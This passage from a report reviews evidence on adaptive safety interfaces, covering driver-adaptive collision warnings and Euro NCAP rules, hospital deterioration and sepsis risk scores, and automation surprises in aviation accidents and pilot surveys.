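Reinmüller studied collision warnings that adapt to the driver in three studies on a test track and in driving simulators. The first used warnings that adapted to whether the driver was talking with a passenger, and examined how knowing about the adaptation affected drivers. The second used a more realistic warning that changed the type of signal when the driver was distracted, and tested what happened when the adaptation failed. In the third, software detected distraction in real time, and Reinmüller looked for riskier driving and greater involvement in other tasks.

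Participants generally accepted the adaptive warnings, which could reduce the effects of distraction. But when they knew how the system worked, they changed their behaviour in harmful ways. Their performance and safety clearly suffered when they expected the stronger support for distracted drivers and did not get it. Merely expecting to use an adaptive warning could also make people drive worse.

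This makes SAVE-IT's advice harder to follow. Smith and colleagues concluded that drivers need to understand adaptive features, but understanding them seems to encourage drivers to depend on them. Hiding the adaptation is unlikely to help, since drivers may work it out after enough warnings. Designers could explain when the system fails as well as when it helps, but researchers would have to test whether that makes drivers more careful.

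The SAVE-IT drives were too short to answer this. Each Michigan driver used the adaptive version on the road for only about two hours, with an experimenter in the back seat.

### What Euro NCAP rewards in 2026

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings of new cars, now rewards manufacturers for linking warnings to the driver's state. Version 1.2 of its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), published in July, defines a "high sensitivity mode" in which safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's state. The definition appears under impaired driving, but a car must also change its sensitivity for distracted drivers to earn full points.

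Driver monitoring is worth up to 25 points. The table combines the points for warning the driver with those for changing how the car's safety systems respond.

| Driver's state | Warning | Response of safety systems |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Repeated short looks away | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Drowsiness or other impairment | 1 | 3 |
| Microsleep (eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
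| Sleep | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unresponsive | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **17.5** |

If the driver is unresponsive, the car must stop safely or slow to below 10 km/h. If the driver falls asleep or has a microsleep, the car can switch on assisted steering and speed control instead of becoming more sensitive. Higher sensitivity can therefore account for up to 15.5 of the 25 points.

Forward collision warnings or automatic braking must start at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. The earlier timing must take effect within one second of the driver looking away. It must last for at least two seconds after a distracted driver becomes attentive again or, after a short glance away, until the driver has looked steadily ahead for at least one second. For an impaired driver, it lasts until the journey ends or the monitoring system establishes that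 the impairment has passed, and the driver cannot reset it.

Monitoring must be on at the start of every journey, and turning it off must take more than a single quick button press. To earn full points, it must detect eye movements as well as head movements, including looks towards a phone in the driver's lap, which the SAVE-IT camera could have missed. If the camera stops working, for example because of dark sunglasses, the car must alert the driver within ten seconds.

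The minimum required change in forward warnings is 200 milliseconds, or only 2 metres in the example with the van, while the SAVE-IT warning could move by 30 metres. In a car that only just meets the requirement, an error in assessing the driver would therefore have little effect, but distracted drivers would also get little extra time. Manufacturers can choose a larger change.

Euro NCAP's rules for lane support carry more risk. They require cars to make lane support less sensitive when the driver is attentive and unimpaired, and allow cars to withhold warnings and interventions completely. As in SAVE-IT, a driver whom the car wrongly judges to be attentive could then drift out of the lane without warning.

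How often this happens depends on the monitoring system's recall for distracted and impaired drivers. Manufacturers must report this figure, and test laboratories check a selection of driver states. At a recall of 90%, the system classifies one in ten distracted drivers as attentive, and those drivers may get no lane warning. They may be the ones in most danger, for example if the system has trouble recognising someone who stares straight ahead while falling asleep.

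SAVE-IT provides less support for distraction warnings. In its simulator experiments, telling drivers in real time that they were distracted reduced the time they spent looking away but did not help them avoid collisions. In some cases, they reacted slightly more slowly when the vehicle ahead braked. Giving drivers a report on their driving after each trip worked better. By the fourth drive, drivers who received these reports braked significantly faster than those who had received no feedback.

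## Risk scores on hospital screens: trials and monitoring of systems in use

Many hospitals have two things that the SAVE-IT road trials lacked: learned risk models that already run on their patients around the clock, and records of who dies, who goes to intensive care and how long each patient stays. Depending on the system, a high score can interrupt a doctor with an alert, colour or reorder the patient list, or mark an X-ray image.

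Most of the systems in this section combine a learned model, a changing interface and trained operators. Several predict deterioration, which usually means an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. Others predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

### Nurses who screen the alerts

The US health-care provider Kaiser Permanente uses the Advance Alert Monitor in its 21 hospitals in Northern California. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe the system in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Every hour, a statistical model estimates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours from vital signs, laboratory tests, existing illnesses and other data in the electronic record. The system sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%. This produces about one new alert a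 day for every 35 patients, with a recall of 49%.

The threshold formula supports an 8% threshold if a missed deterioration is about 11.5 times as bad as a needless alert. Needless alerts do little harm in this system because ward staff do not see them. At two pilot hospitals, doctors and nurses could see the scores on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. At the other 19, Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses working elsewhere.

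One of these nurses reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks that staff follow the protocol. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) says this screening spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

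The 19 hospitals started using the system at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays that triggered an alert with 28,462 that would have triggered one if the system had been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second had died. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimate that the system prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients.

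However, only the first three hospitals started in a random order, and practical considerations decided the order of the rest, so this was not a randomised trial. At the seven hospitals that started by the end of 2017, unadjusted mortality after an alert fell from about 21% to 16%. At the six that started in November 2018 or later, it fell from about 20% to 11%, although they had used the system for less than four months. A programme that depends on training and new routines is unlikely to work best in its first weeks, so part of the unadjusted fall probably had other causes.

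Escobar and colleagues adjusted for long-term trends but say they cannot rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. They found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or which treatments they gave. One of the few differences was that fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. With so few changes in care, it is hard to say how the system might have saved lives.

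### Why quick responses look better than they are

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to predict sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up alert that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ failure. TREWS alerts the staff treating the patient, who evaluate each alert and confirm it if they agree.

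Roy Adams and colleagues studied TREWS at five hospitals, where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a research review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

The TREWS study compared two groups of patients who all had alerts, so it does not show that the system reduces deaths by 18.7%. The groups may also have differed in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients with late responses may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could affect their survival with or without an alert.

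An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 alerts occur on quiet shifts and 1,000 on busy ones. Also suppose that patients die more often on busy shifts because all their care is slower, and that answering the alert quickly does not affect their survival.

| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered quickly | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
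| Deaths among these patients | 96 (12%) | 80 (20%) | 176 (14.7%) |
| Alerts answered late | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Deaths among these patients | 24 (12%) | 120 (20%) | 144 (18.0%) |

In this example, quick responses to alerts appear to reduce mortality by 3.3 percentage points, or 18.5%, even though they have no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many factors, so a hidden factor could explain their whole result only if it were still this strong after the adjustment. Staffing is one possible factor. The patient's condition is another, because doctors may confirm an alert quickly when the signs of sepsis are obvious and hesitate over patients with several illnesses who are more likely to die anyway. If staff instead respond first to the sickest patients, quick responses will look less useful than they are.

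A fairer test compares all patients in places with the system to all patients in places without it, regardless of how staff respond to it. A trial in Thailand did this for sepsis alerts in an emergency department. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. This is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment, although faster treatment does not guarantee that more patients survive. Only three of the 11 studies in that review examined care or patient outcomes rather than just the accuracy of the predictions.

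### A score based on nurses' concern

The CONCERN trial, which Sarah Rossetti and colleagues published in April 2025, randomised hospital units instead of comparing fast and slow responses. Its model looks for signs that nurses are worried about a patient, such as checking the patient more often or at unusual times, and writing more comments in the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the design, reports that other staff rarely view these comments. CONCERN turns the pattern into a risk score that is shown to doctors and nurses and is meant to encourage them to discuss the patient. The model updates the score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

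The trial ran in 74 units in two health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarises medical research, reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the score and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death per 250 patients. The raw difference is a 42% reduction, but *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives 35.6%, probably because the researchers adjusted for differences between the units. The article also reports that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower.

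Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Kaiser or TREWS results, but the trial randomised 74 whole units, which protects less against chance differences than randomising 60,000 patients separately would. The reduction is also surprisingly large for a score built from what nurses already know. One explanation is that doctors learn something new from the score. A nurse who has checked a patient five times in an hour already knows it, but a doctor elsewhere in the hospital may not.

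Over months, the nurses' behaviour could also change the score. If nurses check a patient less often because the score is low, the model receives fewer signs of concern and the score stays low. If they learn that extra notes raise the score, they may write more when they want a doctor to come, which could make the score more useful or easier to ignore.

Warnings also create work for other departments. Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial, was impressed by the results but advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting a similar system. At Kaiser, intensive care admissions after an alert fell by 9%, so early warnings do not always increase admissions.

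### Too many alerts

Epic, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and others published an independent check in 2021. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives their figures for 38,455 hospital stays. Recall was 33% and precision 12%, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of the patients who did not have sepsis.

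These figures imply that the model flagged about 180 of every 1,000 patients. About 22 of the 180 had sepsis, and the model missed another 44 patients who had it. A doctor who investigated every alert would find about seven false ones for each correct one. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

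Many of the correct alerts may have given doctors no new information. According to the same commentary, the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before a blood culture was ordered. These figures probably measure how well the model ranked patients by risk, since recall was much lower. On that scale, 50% is no better than guessing. The commentary concludes that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicion. CONCERN also detects suspicion, but it can pass a nurse's concern on to a doctor, which is much more useful than alerting doctors to their own suspicion.

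Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version combines many decision trees and learns from each hospital's patients, whereas the first used the same fixed weights everywhere. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

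Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. With both versions set to a recall of 60%, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one. The table shows how much the new version's results varied. The shares of patients flagged and the last row are calculated from the reported figures.

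| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at which 60% of cases are caught | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision, counting each patient once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall including those cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

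The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so the number of alerts per case is much higher than one would expect from the precision. A score that stays above the threshold for two hours can count as eight alerts. Hospitals can silence repeats, for example for eight hours after the first alert, but this does not make the first alert more accurate.

Some patients meet the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the hospital has the blood count the model needs. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients when calculating recall. They may already be so ill that staff do not need a warning, but with them included, the model would catch fewer than 60% of a hospital's sepsis cases.

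The thresholds in the first row show why each hospital needs its own tests. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would get fewer alerts but catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would show this. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation checked a full year of predictions from its own deterioration model, covering 2024, before putting the model into use in May 2025.

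For patients it flagged correctly, the new model typically gave a warning between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. That could be early enough to matter, but the study did not test whether fewer patients died. As with the go-around signals, an alert can also lead to the action used to judge whether it was correct. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small.

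### One radiologist or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The score also determined whether suspicious areas were marked on the image. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without the software. Because the radiologists were looking for cancers already present, MASAI tested a display that changes with the score, but not a forecast of danger in a process that operators must control.

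An early analysis of 80,033 women mainly checked safety. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, published in July 2026, gives the later results. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists had 44% fewer images to read with the software. If this saving came only from replacing two readers with one, a single radiologist read about 88% of the images. Interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, were 12% less common with the software. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the software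 was no worse than normal reading. The share of cancers that screening detected was significantly higher with the software, by 6.7 percentage points, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

MASAI therefore showed that one radiologist with software could replace two for most images without apparent loss. That result depends on the software giving few cancers a low score. In *Performance across different versions*, the version that MASAI used gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9%. A newer version gave 93.5% of these cancers a score of 10, but did no better on interval cancers. So an update can change which images get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same rule.

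### Prediction, display, staff and protocol

The studies differ in how well they separate the effect of the prediction from the effects of the changes that came with it. The best evidence on the alert alone comes from an earlier US trial by Kollef and others, which Escobar and colleagues cite. It calculated risk for all patients but displayed alerts for only some. Patients whose alerts were displayed left hospital sooner but were no less likely to die or go to intensive care. Escobar and colleagues also cite a study by Bedoya and others of an automated version of a standard early warning score. The automated score made no difference to deaths or intensive care admissions, and nurses largely ignored it.

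ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish mammography study, tested a prediction without changing the display. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists first read each image without seeing the software's result. If the software gave the image a high enough score, radiologists discussed it even if neither reader had flagged it. This method worked better than conventional reading. The prediction was useful without influencing the radiologists' first readings, although the extra discussions may also have helped.

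| Study | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | Whether the hospital had the alerts, the remote nurses and the response protocol |
| TREWS | How quickly staff confirmed an alert that both groups received |
| CONCERN | Whether the unit had the risk score |
| MASAI | The score, the marks and the number of radiologists |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Whether software could send an image for discussion |
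| Kollef and others | Whether staff saw the alert |

The cause of the Kaiser result is the hardest to identify. Hospitals with the system had rapid-response nurses on duty day and night who had no regular patients. Extra attention from experienced nurses might save ward patients' lives even if a much simpler rule chose the patients. Kaiser also credits workflow changes and close cooperation between staff. Escobar and colleagues say future research should measure how much the model and the response each contribute, and warn that many hospitals may not be able to afford remote nurses.

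Stanford Hospital also combines its deterioration model with a protocol, but shows the alert to ward staff. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how a high score sends an automatic alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who must meet and go through a checklist. At the chosen threshold, precision and recall were both about 20%, so four out of five alerts were false. The meeting might still help some of the patients with false alerts, for example if the nurse mentions a problem unrelated to the model's prediction.

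A trial could separate these effects by dividing hospital units into four groups. One would get the risk score alone, another the extra nurses and checklist alone, a third both, and the last neither. In the second group, nurses would choose patients by a simple rule or their own judgement. If the second and third groups did equally well, the learned model would add little. The trial would need many units, because adding the model to a good response probably makes only a small difference.

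### What staff knew about their patients

CONCERN's designers wanted the score to increase situation awareness and said that a trial would test this. However, the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists only patient outcomes in its specific aim: deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions. The main results of the Kaiser and TREWS studies are also patient outcomes, which matter more than awareness but do not measure it.

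Researchers can't freeze a ward as they can a simulator, but they could ask a nurse or doctor at random moments which patients are most likely to deteriorate in the next 12 hours, and why. They could then compare the answers with what happened, in units with and without a risk score. They could also ask staff how surprised they were each time a patient deteriorated without an alert. With a recall of 49%, about half of deteriorations would occur without one.

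The Kaiser study provides some evidence about patients without alerts. If staff had neglected them because of the system, more of them would probably have died. Escobar and colleagues found no sign of this in 504,889 hospital stays, where the risk of death was 3% lower with the system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But ward staff at Kaiser never saw a reassuringly low score. A doctor who sees one beside a patient's name may decide to visit that patient last, and the Kaiser results cannot show how often this would happen or how much harm it would do.

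## Automation surprise in accident reports, pilot surveys and simulator studies

The hospital studies counted deaths and transfers but did not record how often the software surprised staff. Aviation researchers have been asking pilots about such surprises since the 1980s. Their studies involved trained operators and automation that changed its own behaviour, but no learned risk model. In most cases the change affected how the aircraft flew as well as what the screen showed.

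### What surprised airline pilots

In the late 1980s, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots about their highly automated cockpit. About 55% of those with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation is trying to do, such as hold a chosen rate of descent or follow a programmed path.

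Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. It asked for detailed descriptions of surprises involving the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route and can fly the aircraft along it. Only 135 pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the answers show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often.

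The pilots sent 54 reports about entering data, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software and each accepted a different format. Another 38 reports were about how the system calculated climbs and descents. In nine of these, the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending.

One crew worked out why only after passing that point, when their speed had already fallen from 280 to 190 knots. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not changed the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

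Another 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed outside its target range, and the system switched to another mode to protect the aircraft. The rate could then change dramatically. These surprises are the closest in the survey to those of a risk-driven interface, because the system changed by itself in response to a sign of danger, though the trigger was a fixed rule about airspeed.

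Sarter and Woods also watched experienced pilots learning to fly an automated aircraft in a simulator. They concluded from the two studies that pilots become proficient at standard tasks, but that even those with considerable experience have trouble following what the system is doing in some situations. They attributed part of the difficulty to displays that show little about the system's state.

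Sarter and Woods argue in a later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, that this is a drawback of flexibility. A system with many modes can suit many situations, but the person supervising it has to know what each mode does, choose among them, and keep track of which one is active.

### How a surprise develops

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how automation surprises happen. The crew are wrong about what the automation will do. This may be because of a mistaken input, or because the system changed mode based on earlier inputs, its own logic and its sensors. The crew generally do not notice the mismatch on the displays, and discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off.

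In the speed protection case, a pilot selects a steep descent and the airspeed leaves its target range. The automation changes mode, and a short label on one of the flight displays changes too. The pilot, who still expects the selected rate of descent, is looking elsewhere and notices the mode change only when the aircraft's movement changes.

The delay matters because the crew cannot start to recover until they notice. If they take ten seconds to notice a descent of 6,000 feet per minute, the aircraft has already lost 1,000 feet (about 300 metres), roughly the vertical separation that radar controllers require between aircraft.

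According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the operator.
- The operator's understanding of how it works has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

A risk-driven interface always meets the first condition, because it is designed to change without an instruction. It will often meet the second if it uses a learned model, because the model's output is hard to anticipate. Feedback depends more on the design. A marker that turns red makes the change visible, but while it stays yellow, the operator cannot tell whether the estimate is close to the threshold.

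Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and what a person expected, from startle, a physical reaction to an intense or threatening stimulus. A loud alarm can startle an operator who was expecting it. A risk marker that quietly disappears can surprise an operator without startling them, which makes the change easier to miss.

Woods and Sarter also expect automation to be hardest to deal with when operators are already busy. When a process goes wrong or speeds up, operators have more to monitor, decide and communicate. If they also have to work out what the automation is doing, their workload grows further.

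### How often surprises happen

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how common automation surprises are on ordinary flights. They estimated that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year, but has one serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes of flight control, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

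*Models of Automation Surprise* is a second analysis of the survey, which asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In response, 180 pilots described such an event. One pilot explained that if the crew program a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft can turn back towards the start. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

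The survey sensibly asked pilots about their most recent automation surprise, because if asked about any surprise, they would probably have picked the most dramatic. But they may have forgotten minor ones, and pilots who died as a result of an automation surprise could not be surveyed. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports that one of the 180 events damaged the aircraft. With only one case, the true share of surprises that cause damage could be anywhere from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 33.

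Of the pilots who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% had been warned by an alerting system and 5% had been told by a colleague. In the analysis, this counts as evidence that people revise their understanding without outside help. The question's wording probably explains part of the result, since pilots who recall the last time they wondered what the automation was doing will mostly recall events they noticed. The survey could not count mode changes that went unnoticed because they made no difference.

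The causes are also uncertain. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of events, which the analysis interprets as a lack of understanding because aviation systems rarely fail. That may be true, but the pilots did not report a lack of understanding. The analysis also reports that over-trust or complacency accounted for only 12% of causes, but pilots could name several causes, and the 38 mentions of over-trust amount to 21% of the 180 events.

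De Boer and Hurts conclude that automation surprises come from complex systems and interfaces rather than from errors in pilots' thinking. The survey is consistent with this, but it cannot rule out such errors, because pilots may not recognise their own inattention.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing everyone on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

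The stall warning sounded, but it relied on angle-of-attack sensors, and the aircraft's computers rejected the sensors' readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was too low. As the aircraft fell with its nose high, the measured airspeed dropped below that limit and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, as pilots do to recover from a stall, the measured airspeed rose, the readings became valid and the warning returned.

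The warning therefore returned when the pilot made the right correction and stopped when he reversed it. A crew who did not know the rule could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. French investigators reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders, but recorders cannot show how the pilots interpreted it. The warning had also sounded for a long time before it first stopped, and the crew had not mentioned it, so the rule can explain at most part of the accident.

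The rule treated a lack of valid evidence as a lack of danger. A learned risk model can make the same mistake. Such models often replace a missing measurement with a typical value, which tends to make the situation look more normal than it is. The sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested had no reliable score for some patients because their blood counts had not yet arrived. On a screen that shows only high scores, those patients would look the same as low-risk patients.

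### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. Both had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. In each accident that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly even though the aircraft was not about to stall. The pilots could counter each movement, but MCAS then activated again.

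Boeing had left MCAS out of its pilot manuals, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to expect it. They had to identify an unknown function from its effects on the aircraft while dealing with other warnings caused by the same sensor. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines how pilots should respond to such movements. The Ethiopian crew therefore had more information, but still lost control.

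The accidents also show a problem with judging a danger signal by its average precision. If a sensor works on almost every flight, the function that uses it will have a good record, but once the sensor fails, every signal based on it may be false for the rest of the flight. The same would apply to a learned model that depended heavily on one faulty input, and the operator would get its false signals one after another instead of spread over months.

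### What the accidents can show about risk models

None of these three accidents involved a learned risk model. The stall warning and MCAS both applied fixed rules to sensor readings. MCAS also moved the aircraft's controls, so it had a much higher degree of automation than a marker that changes colour. If a risk model turned a marker red because of a faulty sensor, the controller would have to deal with a false warning, but no machine would act on it.

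The accidents show that a warning can stop while the danger continues, and that a single bad input can produce a convincing but false sign of danger. A learned model could fail in either way, but the accidents cannot show whether it would do so more or less often than the systems involved. It can combine many inputs, so it may be less sensitive to any one of them.

Learned models make it harder to teach operators why an interface behaves as it does, because a model that combines dozens of variables may not reduce to a short rule. In the Air France case, investigators could state exactly why the warning stopped, and an airline could teach pilots that rule in a few minutes.

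### Four surprises a risk-driven interface could cause

An interface can surprise an operator by changing, failing to change, changing back, or removing something. The table gives an invented example of each and the closest cases that researchers or investigators have observed.

| Surprise | Example | Closest observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| An unexplained change | A plant operator's screen switches to the cooling system, although every reading there looks normal | Uncommanded mode changes in the 737-300 survey; MCAS |
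| An expected change that does not come | An arriving aircraft is obviously too fast, so a controller waits for its marker to turn red, but it stays yellow | Descents that did not start; drivers in Reinmüller's experiments who did not get the stronger warning they expected |
| A change back at a bad moment | A sensor slips off a patient's finger, and the patient drops down the risk list while the nurse is calling for help | The stall warning on Air France 447 |
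| Information removed when needed | During an emergency, a display hides minor alarms, including the one that would show where a leak is | Drone pilots in the experiment by Xu and colleagues who missed information that the display had left out |

All four have therefore happened in some form, but none of these cases involved an interface driven by a learned estimate of outside danger. The evidence for the fourth is the weakest, because the drone pilots reported only stress and insecurity.

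An unexplained change takes up the operator's time even when the model is right. The plant operator has to decide whether to look for a hidden fault in the cooling system or go back to the previous screen. If the model has detected a real but subtle problem, the operator may see normal readings, conclude that the change was a mistake and switch back.

An expected change that does not appear is harder to interpret, because the risk estimate may be low or just below the threshold, or the model may have stopped working. Some collision warning systems also withhold the warning when they classify the driver as attentive. An operator who has come to expect the signal may wait for it and lose time that an operator without the system would have used to respond.

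When the display returns to its low-risk state, the danger may have passed or the system may have lost the evidence for it. These call for opposite responses, but the display may look the same. A single mistaken change back is harder to recognise as a fault than flicker at a threshold, because it looks like a sign that the danger has passed.

Operators are least likely to notice an automation surprise when the interface removes information. They can see that a marker has changed colour, and may wonder why one has not, but a missing alarm leaves nothing on the screen to make them wonder. Laboratory studies may underestimate this problem if they ask people only about what they know they missed.

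### A takeover from shore

A small Norwegian study comes closer to a risk-driven interface, because an AI model responds to a hazard and a person can take over. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested a five-metre autonomous vessel in a harbour. When an alert came, a vision-language model, which interprets images and writes text, used the camera image to choose one of several safe paths or keep the vessel where it was. An operator on shore could take control with a joystick at any time.

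Five people tried the system. They imagined being in charge of ten ferries, one of which had met something its software did not recognise. The hazard was a flag on a buoy, which warns of divers in the water, but the researchers did not tell them this beforehand. The screen showed a warning banner, the model's explanation, a map and the camera picture.

All five participants took over safely and steered to the nearest dock, but several did not understand whether the vessel was already acting on the model's choice or only suggesting it. Some did not realise when the vessel was trying to steer away from the flag. The screen showed when and where the system had detected the hazard, but participants often overlooked this under time pressure. They also found the model's explanation too long to read while deciding what to do.

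Because the software did not track hazards continuously, participants also complained that hazards seemed to "disappear" between camera frames. This made it harder to anticipate whether a suggested path would keep the vessel at a safe distance. The problem resembles an adaptive interface changing back at a bad moment, since the sign of danger disappeared while the hazard was still there.

The joystick may have added to the uncertainty about who was in control, because it took over from the automation gradually. When the operator first moved it, the vessel followed the full automatic command plus half of the operator's, and the operator's share then grew until the automatic command had no effect. This avoids a sudden jump, but it means that the operator and the automation briefly share control. Christensen and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed the shared control.

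The study provides only weak evidence. The participants came from the project's organisation, three had never driven a boat, and none had steered one remotely. All faced the same hazard. A learned model chose the response, but no model predicted the danger because the researchers raised each alert by hand. Still, the participants' comments match what pilots told Sarter and Woods decades earlier. Both groups had trouble telling what the automation was doing, even when the information was on the screen.

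### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators know how an accident ended, so they can easily pick out the important clues. Woods and Sarter note that reviewers often ask how a crew could have missed a critical piece of information. A short mode label, for example, looks obvious when a report prints it by itself, but the crew saw it among many other readings, most of which turned out not to matter.

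Hindsight can also lead investigators to stop too early. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people commonly blame a failure on the erratic performance of the individuals closest to it, and assume the system otherwise worked as designed. Woods and Sarter report that human performance contributes to about 70–75% of aviation mishaps. They see this figure as a reason to pay more attention to human factors, and criticise those who see it as a sign of a human error problem and want to remove people or add procedures.

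A more basic limit is that accident reports have no comparison group. They can show how often a surprise preceded an accident, but not how often a surprise leads to one, which is what designers need to know. If 10,000 pilots each had three surprises a year, and one of those 30,000 surprises ended in an accident, accident reports would cover only that one.

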